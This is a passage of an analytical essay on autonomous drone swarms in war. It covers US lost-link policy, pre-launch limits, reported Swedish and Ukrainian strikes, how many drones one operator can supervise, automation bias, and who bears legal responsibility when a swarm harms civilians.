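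The comparison between soldiers and drones works better from the commander's side. With either, the commander has to decide beforehand how much discretion to give them, based on evidence of their past behaviour, and accept being unable to change the order once contact is lost.

People also keep following orders that no longer apply. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant, held out in the Philippines until 1974 because he thought the leaflets announcing the end of the Second World War were an enemy trick. He stopped only when his former commander came to relieve him in person. A drone that ignores any recall message it cannot authenticate would behave much as Onoda did, and it would be equally sensible to design it that way, since the enemy could have sent the message.

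Drones could well do less harm than soldiers in some situations, because software does not shoot from fear, exhaustion or revenge. Showing this would require evidence of how often each makes mistakes, which the Yuma tests did not provide. Even if drones made fewer mistakes, that would not show that an order to a swarm covers the same things as an order to a patrol.

### The American rule of 2012

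In 2012 the US Department of Defense adopted a rule for lost links in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The rule applied to semi-autonomous weapons, which are intended to attack only targets that a person has selected. When such a weapon was on an uncrewed platform, its designers had to ensure that if it lost communications, it could attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an authorised operator had already selected.

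For these weapons, the rule permitted the first three behaviours in the table and forbade the fourth. It did not allow a semi-autonomous weapon to become autonomous when jammed. The rule did not cover weapons that the Department had designed to be autonomous from the start. The directive set other requirements for those.

So the clause might not have stopped an operational version of CODE from attacking pop-up targets. The Department could have classed the system as autonomous. A lawyer might also have argued, on a generous reading, that "any launcher in this valley" was a specific group of targets that the commander had selected, but the clause would then have forbidden very little.

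The Department updated the directive in 2023. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the revision refined definitions, strengthened testing and review, and kept the core requirement of appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The article does not mention the clause on lost communications, so quoting the 2012 wording as current policy requires checking it against the 2023 text first.

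Gerald Mako, who wrote the article, finds the current directive ambiguous about what counts as appropriate judgement, especially where an enemy contests the radio spectrum. He wants the Pentagon to specify when people can be out of the loop. His request is weak evidence that no clear rule on lost links covers every weapon. It is not evidence that the clause has been removed, because the 2012 version did not cover every weapon either.

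### Limits set before launch

A commander who cannot intervene later can exercise control only through limits set beforehand on area, time, target type and number of attacks. The UN chair's summary, as JURIST reports it, includes a defined perimeter and a request that states ensure a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters. Whether CODE's replanning complies depends on how those parameters are defined. If they are an area, a deadline and a type of target, the drones can rearrange everything inside them, but if they include a list of targets, adding a fifth launcher changes the mission.

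Time is probably the most valuable limit on an order, because information goes out of date quickly. A bus travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers one kilometre a minute, so a bus beside the target two minutes after the commander last looked must have started within 2 kilometres of it, an area of about 13 square kilometres. After half an hour, it could have come from anywhere within 30 kilometres, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. Hills and a shortage of roads would reduce both figures, but a commander can realistically check only the smaller area for traffic. A time limit also works under jamming, because it needs only a clock.

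An **area** limit is only as reliable as the drone's estimate of its own position, and an enemy can make that estimate less accurate by jamming satellite navigation. If the estimate is wrong by 500 metres, the drone may treat a village 400 metres outside the boundary as inside it. The commander can leave a wider margin, but the drones will then search less of the intended area.

How tightly **target type** limits an attack depends on how well the software recognises objects and how distinctive the type is. "Military vehicles" is a much looser limit than "air defence radars" because many civilians own vehicles that resemble military lorries, while few own anything that resembles an air defence radar.

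A limit on the number of attacks helps when the software is wrong in a way nobody anticipated. If the drones may attack only twice, they can make at most two wrong attacks, even if they mistake many tractors for launchers.

That limit is harder to enforce in a group. If jamming splits the six drones into two groups of three that cannot communicate with each other, each group may use the full allowance of two attacks, making four in the valley. The commander can prevent this by authorising two particular drones, before launch, to make one attack each. But if one of them crashes, no other drone can make its attack, and part of the benefit of using a group is lost.

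None of these limits would protect the buses in the convoy if the drones attacked the right lorries on the right road before the deadline. Tight limits make such changes less likely, but they do not help the drones detect one.

### A test in Sweden

In September 2026 news sites reported that a NATO-backed drone had chosen its own target and bombed it. The headline of *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) adds that the drone relied on a map drawn by a person. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, which draws on an Ars Technica report, refers more generally to parameters that people had set.

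The test was part of a BAE Systems Bofors programme and used software from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems. According to Tom's Hardware, someone pressed a button to start the mission. The drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle above the other targets, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds.

This was one drone, not a swarm. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) likewise describes an arctic test with a "single airframe" and calls coordination between several drones the logical next step. Tom's Hardware treats the arctic test as a separate demonstration, and the two accounts do list different target vehicles.

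The test is also only indirect evidence about lost links. The drone did not need communications to complete its mission, but a pilot stood by to take over, which would normally require a link. In TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*, an interviewee involved in the work with BAE said the "perception workload" ran without connectivity, which is a narrower claim than that the drone flew out of contact.

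In a demonstration for the Swedish Air Force, Scaleout deliberately cut the connection to a computer in a laboratory in Uppsala, according to Tom's Hardware. The computer kept analysing images while offline, logged what it detected and sent the log when the connection returned. A commander could learn from such a log what a drone had detected while out of contact, though too late to stop an attack.

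NATO's backing consisted of 100,000 euros, training and access to test sites through DIANA, its accelerator for young technology companies. NATO has not ordered the drone.

### Two attacks in Ukraine

The claim that fully autonomous drones have killed soldiers in Ukraine concerns an attack around mid-2024. It became public in June 2026, when New Scientist reported remarks by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. It was still making news in August 2026.

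Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian summary of that report, gives the most detail about the order. Ten quadcopters had to search a defined part of the front near Bakhmut and destroy whatever their recognition software picked out. They flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to full autonomy. The operators saw no video and could not intervene. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

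The order limited the area and, in practice, the time, since small quadcopters cannot stay up for long. It hardly limited the type of target, and would have covered a soldier who was wounded or trying to surrender as well as one who was firing. The drones were out of contact because the people who launched them had decided beforehand to do without it, not because of jamming, so those people could not have been relying on a chance to correct the order later.

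The evidence for the attack is thin. It comes mainly from one man whose industry benefits from the story, and Small Wars Journal notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. No recording exists, so the Ukrainians sent piloted drones afterwards to inspect the area. Glavcom reports several dead soldiers and a destroyed lorry, while Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports two dead. Such an inspection could find bodies but would struggle to establish how each person died.

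The attack would also have been unusual. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukraine's systems typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely by themselves. Kokhanovskyy said that a defence ministry ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack had prevented wider use.

Small Wars Journal and Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, both call the ten drones a swarm, but neither describes one drone responding to what another did. The published account would fit equally well if each drone had simply attacked whatever it found, so the attack may have been autonomous without being collaborative.

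There is better evidence for an attack in July 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* summarises a New York Times investigation that drew on air defence commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. The drone's computer had no encryption, so investigators could see which kinds of object its developers had trained it to attack.

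People had sent the drone that Ruberry (2026) calls "fully autonomous" in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* towards a particular petrol station. Its software, trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks, chose the final aim point there. Ukrainian officials said that the drone flew in a group of about six that emitted no radio traffic. If so, the drones did not coordinate by radio. They could have followed one another by sight, but nothing in the account suggests that they did.

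The drone failed to clear a block of flats on its way to the petrol station, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Whoever launched it had chosen the place and the kind of target in advance, but those choices did not protect the people under the flight path.

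## How many machines one person can supervise

A working link lets a commander correct an order, but only if the commander has time to notice that something is wrong. Someone watching one drone over the valley road would probably see the two buses join the convoy, while someone supervising sixty drones might never look at that picture, even though it is available.

The number of drones a person can direct, by giving them tasks and keeping them usefully busy, is different from the number of attack decisions a person can judge in a given time. Judging an attack decision means looking at the target and its surroundings before deciding whether to attack. Developers mostly advertise the number of drones. DARPA wanted one person to command six or more aircraft in CODE, and Chinese state media claim 96 for Atlas, but neither figure shows how many targets that person could check.

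### The fan-out estimate

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, a paper from the early 2000s, estimated it from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to put it back on track. Slightly rearranged, their formula is:

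machines per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose each drone can work unattended for 100 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. While one drone works alone, the operator can attend to five others for 20 seconds each, so one operator can supervise 100/20 + 1 = 6 drones. If each drone needs 60 seconds of attention, the formula gives about 2.7, so the operator can supervise only two.

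Olsen and Wood's 2004 conference paper *Fan-out* divides the time a robot stays active after a command by the interaction time, without adding 1. The two versions give the same number if the drone keeps working while the operator deals with it, as a car keeps moving while its driver steers. If the drone stops and waits for instructions, the operator in the first example can still look after six, but on average only five are working at any moment.

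Both versions are probably too optimistic for armed drones. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by putting robots in random places and timing how long they made progress alone. This overestimated how long users would leave the robots alone. Users redirected robots heading into dead ends, and set short, easy goals because they did not trust the robots with harder ones. An operator who worries that a drone might attack a bus would presumably check on it even more often.

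Interaction time also rises with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood divided it into working out which robot needs attention, remembering what that robot was doing, deciding what it should do next, and giving the command. The first two take longer with more robots. If supervising six drones raised interaction time from 20 seconds to 30, fan-out would fall to about four.

Even without that increase, an operator with six drones would have no time for anything but directing them. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) used a closely related measure to work out how an operator could use the free time that a robot leaves. In the first example, an operator with three drones would spend 60 of every 120 seconds directing them and have 60 left for judging targets.

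### Treating a group as one machine

Software can raise fan-out by letting the operator direct a group of drones as one unit. If a group of ten needs no more attention than one drone did, an operator who could direct six drones can direct six groups, or sixty drones.

If each drone finds a possible target every ten minutes, six drones would send the operator one about every 100 seconds, and sixty would send one every ten seconds. The operator would receive ten times as many possible targets but could not judge them any faster, because grouping the drones does not help the operator see whether a lorry is carrying ammunition or vegetables.

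Requests can also arrive in surges that an average doesn't show. Twelve requests spread over an hour, at an illustrative 30 seconds each, make six minutes of work. If all twelve arrive together and must be answered within a minute, a lone operator has five seconds for each. Spending 30 seconds on each would take six people. The lone operator could instead take six minutes, but by then a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour would be 4 kilometres away. Surges are likely whenever a group of drones that shares information comes across a column of vehicles.

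A commander can avoid most of these requests by approving a list or type of target beforehand, but will then know less about each attack.

### What OFFSET tested

DARPA tried much larger numbers in OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme that began in 2017 and aimed to give small infantry units large groups of air and ground robots for operations in cities. According to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021), Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN each built a test system, and together they fielded more than 300 platforms in the programme's last test, at the US Army's Fort Campbell. C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reports that one Raytheon operator controlled 130 physical drones and 30 simulated ones, and one Northrop user controlled 174 platforms.

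In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answered "Yes!" after studying the workload of the two people who took turns commanding the Raytheon-led team's swarm. The researchers' institutions were part of that team.

The commander wore a virtual reality headset that displayed a three-dimensional model of the training town. The commander could start parts of a prepared plan or order a tactic, such as surveying a building, and let the software choose the vehicles. On 16 November the mission opened with eight tactics that sent out dozens of vehicles, so the commander was in effect directing eight tasks.

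Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and a meter recorded the noise in the room. An algorithm used these readings to estimate workload every five seconds and classed a score of 60 or more as overload. Over twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 estimates, or about 3 per cent, reached that level.

This result is only partly reassuring. Both commanders had helped to develop the system, and ordinary soldiers might find it harder to use. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload using average values from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft, although one commander rated vision as the largest part of the work. The overall figure also does not show surges in workload. During the first 35 minutes on 16 November, while official visitors watched, 16 per cent of the estimates showed overload, compared with 5 per cent for the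 rest of the shift.

The commander also had help from a colleague, who specified which plan and tactics to issue, and from others, who swapped batteries and watched for danger. "A single human" sent the swarm its commands, but it took several people to run the mission.

The number of machines is also a little uncertain. On 16 November a lone commander deployed 103 different vehicles, some of them simulated. The only shift in Adams and colleagues' list with as many as 130 physical vehicles had two commanders. C4ISRNET may have taken its figure for a single operator from a shift outside that list, or it may have overlooked the second commander.

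Both commanders said their workload rose when they had to pick individual vehicles. One felt "red lined" when unreliable automatic selection meant doing this continuously. At one point, that commander had to pick out only the simulated drones from a mixed group, knowing that a mistake could endanger people near the real ones. The high fan-out therefore depended on the software choosing vehicles reliably.

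OFFSET hardly tested anyone's judgement about targets. DARPA marked hostile fighters, civilians and other objects with AprilTags, printed codes similar to QR codes. The software looked up each tag's meaning in a table, so nobody had to distinguish a fighter from a civilian in a picture. Adams and colleagues acknowledged that a system that had to recognise real objects might make more errors and increase the workload. The programme had tried live video in earlier exercises, but it was not very useful outdoors because the pictures were poor and the links unreliable.

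C4ISRNET reports that Northrop's group detected about 600 of DARPA's planted items in roughly 20 minutes. A person judging all of them would have had about two seconds for each, though many were clues or background information rather than targets.

### Losing track and stepping in too soon

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of where things are, what they are doing and what will probably happen next. In her 2019 analysis, Verbruggen warned that operators can lose it when they have too much to do or when automation leaves them too little. Supervising a machine is less tiring than steering it, but it can be boring, and an operator who has to take over in an emergency first needs time to work out what is going on. The OFFSET workload estimates never fell low enough to count as too little work. However, those shifts were busy and lasted at most three and a half hours, so they are poor evidence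 about a long, quiet patrol.

Sometimes the problem is an out-of-date display. During one communications failure in OFFSET, position reports arrived at least 30 seconds late. The commanders kept issuing tasks anyway, and one later said, "We were flying blind." After 30 seconds, a drone moving at 10 metres a second would be 300 metres from its displayed position.

An operator may not understand a swarm even with accurate data on the drones' positions. Verbruggen reports that operators often judge a swarm by its physical features, such as its shape, which do not always indicate how well it is performing. This makes it hard to know when to intervene. She describes "neglect benevolence", the finding that a swarm sometimes performs better if the operator waits before giving another command.

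A swarm needs time to respond because its members have to coordinate and move into position. An operator might order three scattered clusters to join up, still see three clusters ten seconds later, and repeat the order. Verbruggen warns that repeated orders to join can break up a partly fragmented swarm further.

Neglect benevolence conflicts with Olsen and Goodrich's assumption, which underlies fan-out, that a robot becomes less effective the longer its operator ignores it. A swarm still carrying out an order may become more effective for a while, so an operator who checks and corrects every group as often as possible could do worse than one who leaves them alone.

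After a mass launch, OFFSET's commanders usually waited while blocked vehicles found their own way out. On 16 November, with visitors watching, the commander began issuing orders early to clear the blockages and was overloaded within the first five minutes. Adams and colleagues did not establish whether the vehicles would have done better if left alone.

An operator can be right to wait while a swarm is forming up, but not when a drone is about to hit a bus. An operator who has learned to be patient with odd movements may not recognise a dangerous one in time. Verbruggen concludes that swarms may be unsuitable for tasks that need constant control or time-critical decisions, which include many military tasks.

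Losses and reinforcements can also affect an operator's workload. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, ran two online studies with 34 people. Participants watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones, one of which vanished. They then reported the missing drone's colour and rated their mental workload. They generally rated their workload as equal or higher when the group had just shrunk by two drones, and as equal or lower after small increases, compared with when its size had stayed the same.

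Larger changes had a different effect. People identified the missing drone less accurately when the group had grown by eight drones than when its size had stayed the same, and more accurately when it had shrunk by eight. The differences in reported workload largely disappeared.

Hunt and colleagues called the results for small changes "modest", and spotting a missing colour is very different from supervising an attack. But if the pattern holds for real operators, losing a couple of drones would not immediately leave a commander with more attention for the rest.

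### Checking what the software proposes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly, or to miss something because the machine did not flag it. Verbruggen notes that people can trust machines too much or too little, especially in the heat of battle. She also warns that an operator who formally decides to strike may not have assessed the machine's recommendation critically.

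If software proposes 100 targets and five are civilian vehicles, a careful reviewer might catch four of the five and wrongly approve one attack. A hurried reviewer who accepts every proposal would wrongly approve five. In both cases, the records would contain a human approval for every attack.

Ukraine's Avengers platform gives some idea of the load human supervisors might face. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article, says that Avengers can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in drone and camera footage. People still validate the targets and allocate the munitions. The article gives no source for this maximum.

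An average of 12,000 assets a week is one every 50 seconds, day and night. Checking each for 30 seconds would take 100 hours, or two and a half people working 40-hour weeks. At five minutes each, it would take 25 people. An army could assign that many people, so the weekly total does not prove that the checks are meaningless. But if a tenth of the week's total arrived in one hour, a lone reviewer would have three seconds for each, and giving each 30 seconds would take ten people. The weekly total matters less than how many people check the targets and how many of these assets anyone proposes to attack.

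The Cipher Brief warns that exhausted analysts could "rubber-stamp" the software's recommendations, and suggests treating approval rates near 100 per cent under heavy load as a warning sign. This is sensible, but a high approval rate can also mean that the software is usually right. If it is right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, even a perfect reviewer would approve 20 proposals in a row about 82 per cent of the time. A better test would be to include known mistakes in training exercises and count how many the reviewers catch.

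Ukraine has avoided this problem for some defensive weapons by not requiring a person to approve each interception. According to The Cipher Brief, its Octopus interceptor can destroy incoming Russian drones without such approval. This is much easier to justify than attacking vehicles without approval, because the drones have nobody on board and a delay could kill people on the ground.

### Whether better displays and more people help

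Supporters of large swarms can reply that improving displays, reducing alerts and dividing roles would give people enough time to judge. The evidence supports this fairly well for directing drones but only weakly for checking targets.

Hunt and colleagues cite earlier research in which summary displays, such as heat maps, could reduce workload, although operators often still wanted to see individual robots, for example to diagnose a fault. A heat map may help an operator send a group to the right part of a valley, but it would not show who is standing beside a launcher.

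Voice control has a similar limit. The Pentagon wants its orchestrator to accept spoken orders, but Olsen and Wood thought giving the command was only a minor part of the time a person spends interacting with several robots. The operator still has to notice the problem and decide what to do. Olsen and Goodrich wrote that if a robot needs very elaborate instructions, giving them can take more effort than the robot's independence saves.

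The Cipher Brief proposes limiting how many priority alerts one person receives, ranking the rest, removing duplicates and showing how confident the software is. It cites no trial of these measures. A limit would give the reviewer more time for each alert, but some rule would have to determine which alerts the reviewer never saw. Removing duplicates seems more promising. If ten drones report the same lorry, the software could send one alert with pictures from several sides, which would give the reviewer more time and more information.

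*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an OFFSET team that split the work of supervising a swarm into five roles over five large field experiments. Its commander set objectives and adjusted the plan but did not directly command the swarm. A separate operator kept track of the situation, reported intelligence and recommended tactics. The team's experience suggests that this arrangement was workable, but it does not show that the commander made better decisions about targets.

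Extra people also have to coordinate with each other. When Adams and colleagues' two commanders ran the swarm together, the first said the workload fell and the second said it rose. The second had to explain actions that might conflict with the first's, and work out which of them had caused an event near the boundary between their areas. Only the first was wearing working sensors, so the second's account can't be checked against measurements. Six people handling a surge of twelve requests would face similar problems, and might approve two attacks on the same lorry.

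In the Swarm Forge incident, commanders rejected the white pickups that the drones had proposed. This is probably the best evidence that people can still exercise judgement, but nobody has published how quickly the proposals arrived.

Commanders can also make decisions before the surge. Verbruggen contrasts two American air defence systems. Commanders using the naval system Aegis write instructions for each mission, including limits on what the system may do in particular situations. Patriot operators choose from modes programmed by the system's designers. The Aegis approach gives the commander more influence without adding decisions during the attack.

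The drones could also wait for the person to decide. If each decision takes 30 seconds, one person can judge two targets a minute, however many drones are in the air. A commander could have the group hold further attacks until someone was free to judge the next target, and accept that part of the column would escape.

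## Who answers for what the group does

When a commander judges each target, a court can examine what that person saw and decided about a particular vehicle. If a group of drones chooses the target, the court has to look further back, at the order, the settings and the software, and it may find that several people each played a small part.

Machines cannot be legally responsible, so responsibility has to fall on a person or an institution. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a study for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, explains most of the legal ways to assign it.

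| Form of responsibility | Who answers | What a claimant or prosecutor must prove |
|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The state | Conduct that the law attributes to the state and that breaches one of its obligations |
| Individual criminal responsibility | A person who commits, orders or assists a war crime | A prohibited act and a guilty state of mind |
| Command responsibility | A superior | A crime by subordinates under the superior's effective control, which the superior knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish |
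| Makers' liability | A developer or company | In criminal law, assistance to a war crime; in civil law, usually a defect or carelessness that caused the harm |

### States

An attack by a state's own forces is easy to attribute, because the state answers for what its armed forces do, even if they exceed their orders. It does not matter which of six drones hit a civilian or whether anyone expected it to. A private developer's conduct counts as the state's only in limited cases, such as when the developer acted under the state's direction or control. But the state can also be responsible for its own failures, such as not training the people who use the weapon.

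Proving a breach is harder. The general rules on state responsibility do not require fault, but the particular rule at issue may. Lawyers disagree, for instance, about whether the ban on making civilians "the object of attack" covers mistakes. Bo and colleagues report that the United States holds that harm from an accident or equipment malfunction is not in itself a violation, while Switzerland holds that states remain responsible for unlawful harm from their autonomous weapons, including harm caused by a malfunction.

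A swarm makes this dispute harder to settle because six drones can wrongly attack a bus together even when each one follows its rules correctly. An investigator would then find no broken part. The state could call the attack an unforeseeable accident, and its critics could say that better testing would have revealed the risk.

Groups that include drones from two states raise a further problem. If an ally's drone wrongly identifies a vehicle and another state's drone attacks it, the ally would be responsible for assisting a wrongful act only if it knew the circumstances. An ally that believed its own report would not have known them, so most of the responsibility would probably fall on the state whose drone attacked.

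### Individuals and commanders

A war crimes prosecutor has to prove what someone was thinking. Under Additional Protocol I, the person must have attacked civilians "wilfully". The Red Cross and several international tribunals take this to include recklessness, which means knowing about an unjustifiable risk and taking it anyway. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, uses the word "intentionally", which many scholars think excludes recklessness. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the court.

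Someone who programs a swarm to hunt civilians would be guilty under both treaties. Someone who launches a swarm knowing that it often mistakes tractors for launchers might be guilty under the Protocol but not the Statute. Someone who never asks how often it makes mistakes would probably be guilty under neither because, according to Bo and colleagues, negligence is not enough for these crimes under either treaty. National criminal law or military discipline might still apply.

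A swarm makes guilty knowledge harder to prove because different people may know different parts of the risk. An engineer may know how often one drone is wrong, a tactics officer may know that one report is enough to trigger an attack, and the commander may know that the valley is full of farms. Only someone who knew all three facts would see how dangerous the mission was, and a prosecutor generally cannot prove one person's guilt by combining what all three knew.

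Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes committed by subordinates. People often confuse this with a commander's responsibility for giving an order. The doctrine looks promising for autonomous weapons because a prosecutor may only have to prove that the commander should have known of the crimes, but it normally requires a subordinate who committed one. A drone cannot form criminal intent, and the operators may not have committed a crime either.

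Some scholars think a commander's relationship with an autonomous weapon is close enough to one with a human subordinate for a court to apply the doctrine of command responsibility. This view fits badly with the principle, agreed by states in 2019, that accountability cannot be transferred to machines. A court would also have to decide whether the commander had effective control. Some writers think a commander has this only while able to monitor the weapon in real time and abort the attack, which would exclude a group of drones that had lost its communications link.

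In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Gerald Mako writes that command responsibility "fails" when applied to these weapons, but later recommends it as a key way to hold commanders accountable. He argues that a commander could be liable for deploying a weapon with serious, foreseeable defects. This seems fair, but the liability would rest on the commander's own reckless decision rather than on a failure to control subordinates, so a prosecutor would still have to deal with the dispute about recklessness.

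### Makers

A developer can in principle be guilty of assisting a war crime. But the Rome Statute requires the developer to have acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and a company that only wants to sell software does not have that purpose. The developer may also have finished the work before the war began, which is another obstacle to holding them responsible.

Several companies may supply different parts of a swarm, and its users may add their own tactics, as DARPA intended with CODE. The recognition software and the coordination software could each meet their specifications, and the swarm could still attack a bus because of how the two interact. It would then be hard to prove that any one company had sold a defective product.

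Victims can bring civil claims without proving a crime, but Mako points out that state immunity often protects governments from being sued and that evidence about the weapon may be classified. American contractors have an additional defence. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government about dangers that only the contractor knew of.

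If the Pentagon had approved a rule that one drone's report was enough to trigger an attack, the company that programmed it could probably use this defence unless it had hidden test results showing how often the rule led to mistakes. The defence therefore gives makers a reason to disclose problems, even though it makes compensation harder to get.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some actions of machines that learn. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Their main reasoning can be put in four steps:

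1. A person is responsible for a harm only if that person had enough control over what caused it, or could have foreseen it.
2. When an autonomous weapon chooses a target, nobody has enough control over that choice or could have foreseen it.
3. The weapon cannot be responsible.
4. So nobody is responsible.

Sparrow argued that it is unethical to fight with weapons if nobody can be held responsible for the deaths they cause. He considered whether the programmer, the commander or the machine could be held responsible. The programmer may have warned everyone about the weapon's limits, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing a machine makes no sense.

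Matthias defended premise 2 by pointing out that a machine can keep learning after it leaves its maker, so the maker can no longer predict what it will do. The premise could also hold for a swarm that learns nothing, because drones with fixed rules can still interact in ways that nobody expected.

The best objection to the argument is that "foreseen" means different things in premises 1 and 2. Suppose a man drives a van knowing that its brakes fail about once in fifty journeys. He cannot foresee which journey it will be or whom he will hit, but he is clearly responsible when he hits someone. Premise 1 is plausible only if foreseeing that kind of harm is enough, while premise 2 is plausible only if "foreseen" refers to the particular attack. If both premises use the same meaning, at least one of them looks false in most realistic cases.

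On this view, a commander who deploys a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict is answerable for deploying it, and claiming not to have known what it would do is closer to admitting fault than to excusing it.

A defender of the argument can reply, with some justification, that being responsible for taking a risk is not the same as being responsible for a killing. If each mission has a 2 per cent chance of an attack on civilians, a commander who launches one mission takes a fairly small risk. A commander who launches a hundred, with independent risks, has an 87 per cent chance of at least one such attack (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). That commander can expect an attack on civilians without being able to say on which mission it will happen. Criminal liability tends to depend on what the accused knew about a particular attack, so a court may treat the hundred missions as a hundred small risks.

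The commander may also have behaved well. If careful tests showed that the weapon hardly ever made mistakes, and it then made one, it might be unfair to blame anyone. But ordinary weapons also kill people in accidents that nobody could reasonably have prevented, and few people conclude that those weapons are therefore unethical. Sparrow could answer that here the weapon *chose* the victim, but it is not obvious why that should matter if its choice was no more likely to be wrong than a careful soldier's.

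Another reply is that the state is responsible whatever any individual intended. This works better for compensation than for blame. A state can pay a victim's family without anyone deciding which person acted badly, but Sparrow wanted a person who could be held to account. Some of the state's obligations may also cover only deliberate attacks, so the state may not be legally responsible for every mistake.

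So the argument supports only the narrower claim that the people responsible when a swarm kills civilians may have been reckless or careless in ways that international criminal law does not punish. It does not show that nobody is morally responsible. States could close the gap in criminal law without first deciding whether machines make choices.

### The four difficulties

Burak Oktenli's Lieber Institute article lists four reasons why accountability is difficult for autonomous weapons and attributes them to a 2022 SIPRI study by Vincent Boulanin. Boulanin wrote the study with Marta Bo and Laura Bruun.

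Three of Oktenli's reasons match the study: how the law applies to these weapons is unsettled, their unpredictability makes older legal disputes worse, and they involve so many people that responsibility becomes diffuse. A later SIPRI report, *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, also found that how the law applies remains unclear or disputed in some respects.

Oktenli's remaining reason is that a commander cannot easily foresee what the weapon will do, which the study by Bo and colleagues discusses under unpredictability. The study's own fourth point is about investigation. Investigators may be unable to find out why the software reached a decision, but digital logs could make it easier to trace conduct to particular people. Oktenli discusses logs elsewhere in his article, but his summary of the study leaves out this possible benefit.

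He also calls the difficulty "practical rather than doctrinal", which is hard to reconcile with his own list, which begins with unsettled law. Even with a perfect record of an attack, a court would have to decide whether recklessness is enough for a war crime.

### One attack or many?

*Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that definitions should single out weapons that can swarm, because swarming raises distinct legal and ethical concerns. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) argues that a swarm has all the problems of a single autonomous weapon and may add others, such as what an armed drone does after losing contact with the group or its leader.

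A less obvious problem is what to count as an attack. The proportionality rule weighs the civilian harm expected from "an attack" against the expected military advantage. Suppose six drones are to strike six missile launchers. Five launchers are in open fields, but the sixth is beside a farmhouse, and the commander expects the strike on it to kill four civilians. If the plan counts as one attack, those deaths are weighed against destroying all six launchers, but if it counts as six, they are weighed against destroying only the one beside the farmhouse. The law sets no fixed ratio of civilian deaths to military advantage, but a commander could justify the plan much more easily if it counts as one attack.

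Strikes should sometimes be judged together. Suppose six relay stations support an air defence network, any one of which can keep it running, and each strike on a station is expected to kill one civilian. Destroying one station achieves nothing by itself, so each strike would look unjustified alone, even though disabling the whole network might justify the six deaths.

The legal texts do not settle what counts as a single attack. Additional Protocol I defines an attack but, as Bo and colleagues point out, does not specify when one begins or ends. The United Kingdom declared when it joined the Protocol that it would assess the military advantage from an attack as a whole and not only from its parts, and the Rome Statute refers to the "overall" advantage. But the Protocol forbids bombardments that treat clearly separate military targets in a town or similar area as a single target. Bo and colleagues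 leave open whether this rule could make it unlawful for an autonomous weapon to strike several distinct targets without human authorisation, or whether the attack would be lawful as long as the targets formed part of one larger objective.

A sensible approach would apply two tests. The expected harm from the whole operation must not be excessive, and neither must the harm from any strike the commander could leave out, compared with what would be lost by leaving it out. The relay stations might pass both tests, since the network would keep working if even one were spared. The strike beside the farmhouse could fail the second, because the drones could spare that launcher and still destroy the other five.

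The duty to minimise civilian harm supports this approach. A swarm also makes the approach more practical, because a commander can hold back one drone far more easily than part of an artillery barrage. The counting problem hardly arises under the duty to distinguish civilians from military targets. A deliberate attack by one drone on a vehicle identified as a bus is not excused by the other five drones' attacks on launchers.

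### When no single record shows the decision

In a swarm, each drone's log might contain only its own reading and the messages it received. The decision to attack comes from combining the readings, so it might not appear in any single log. Someone with all the logs and the rule for combining the readings could still work it out, just as someone with all the ballots and the voting rule can work out who won an election.

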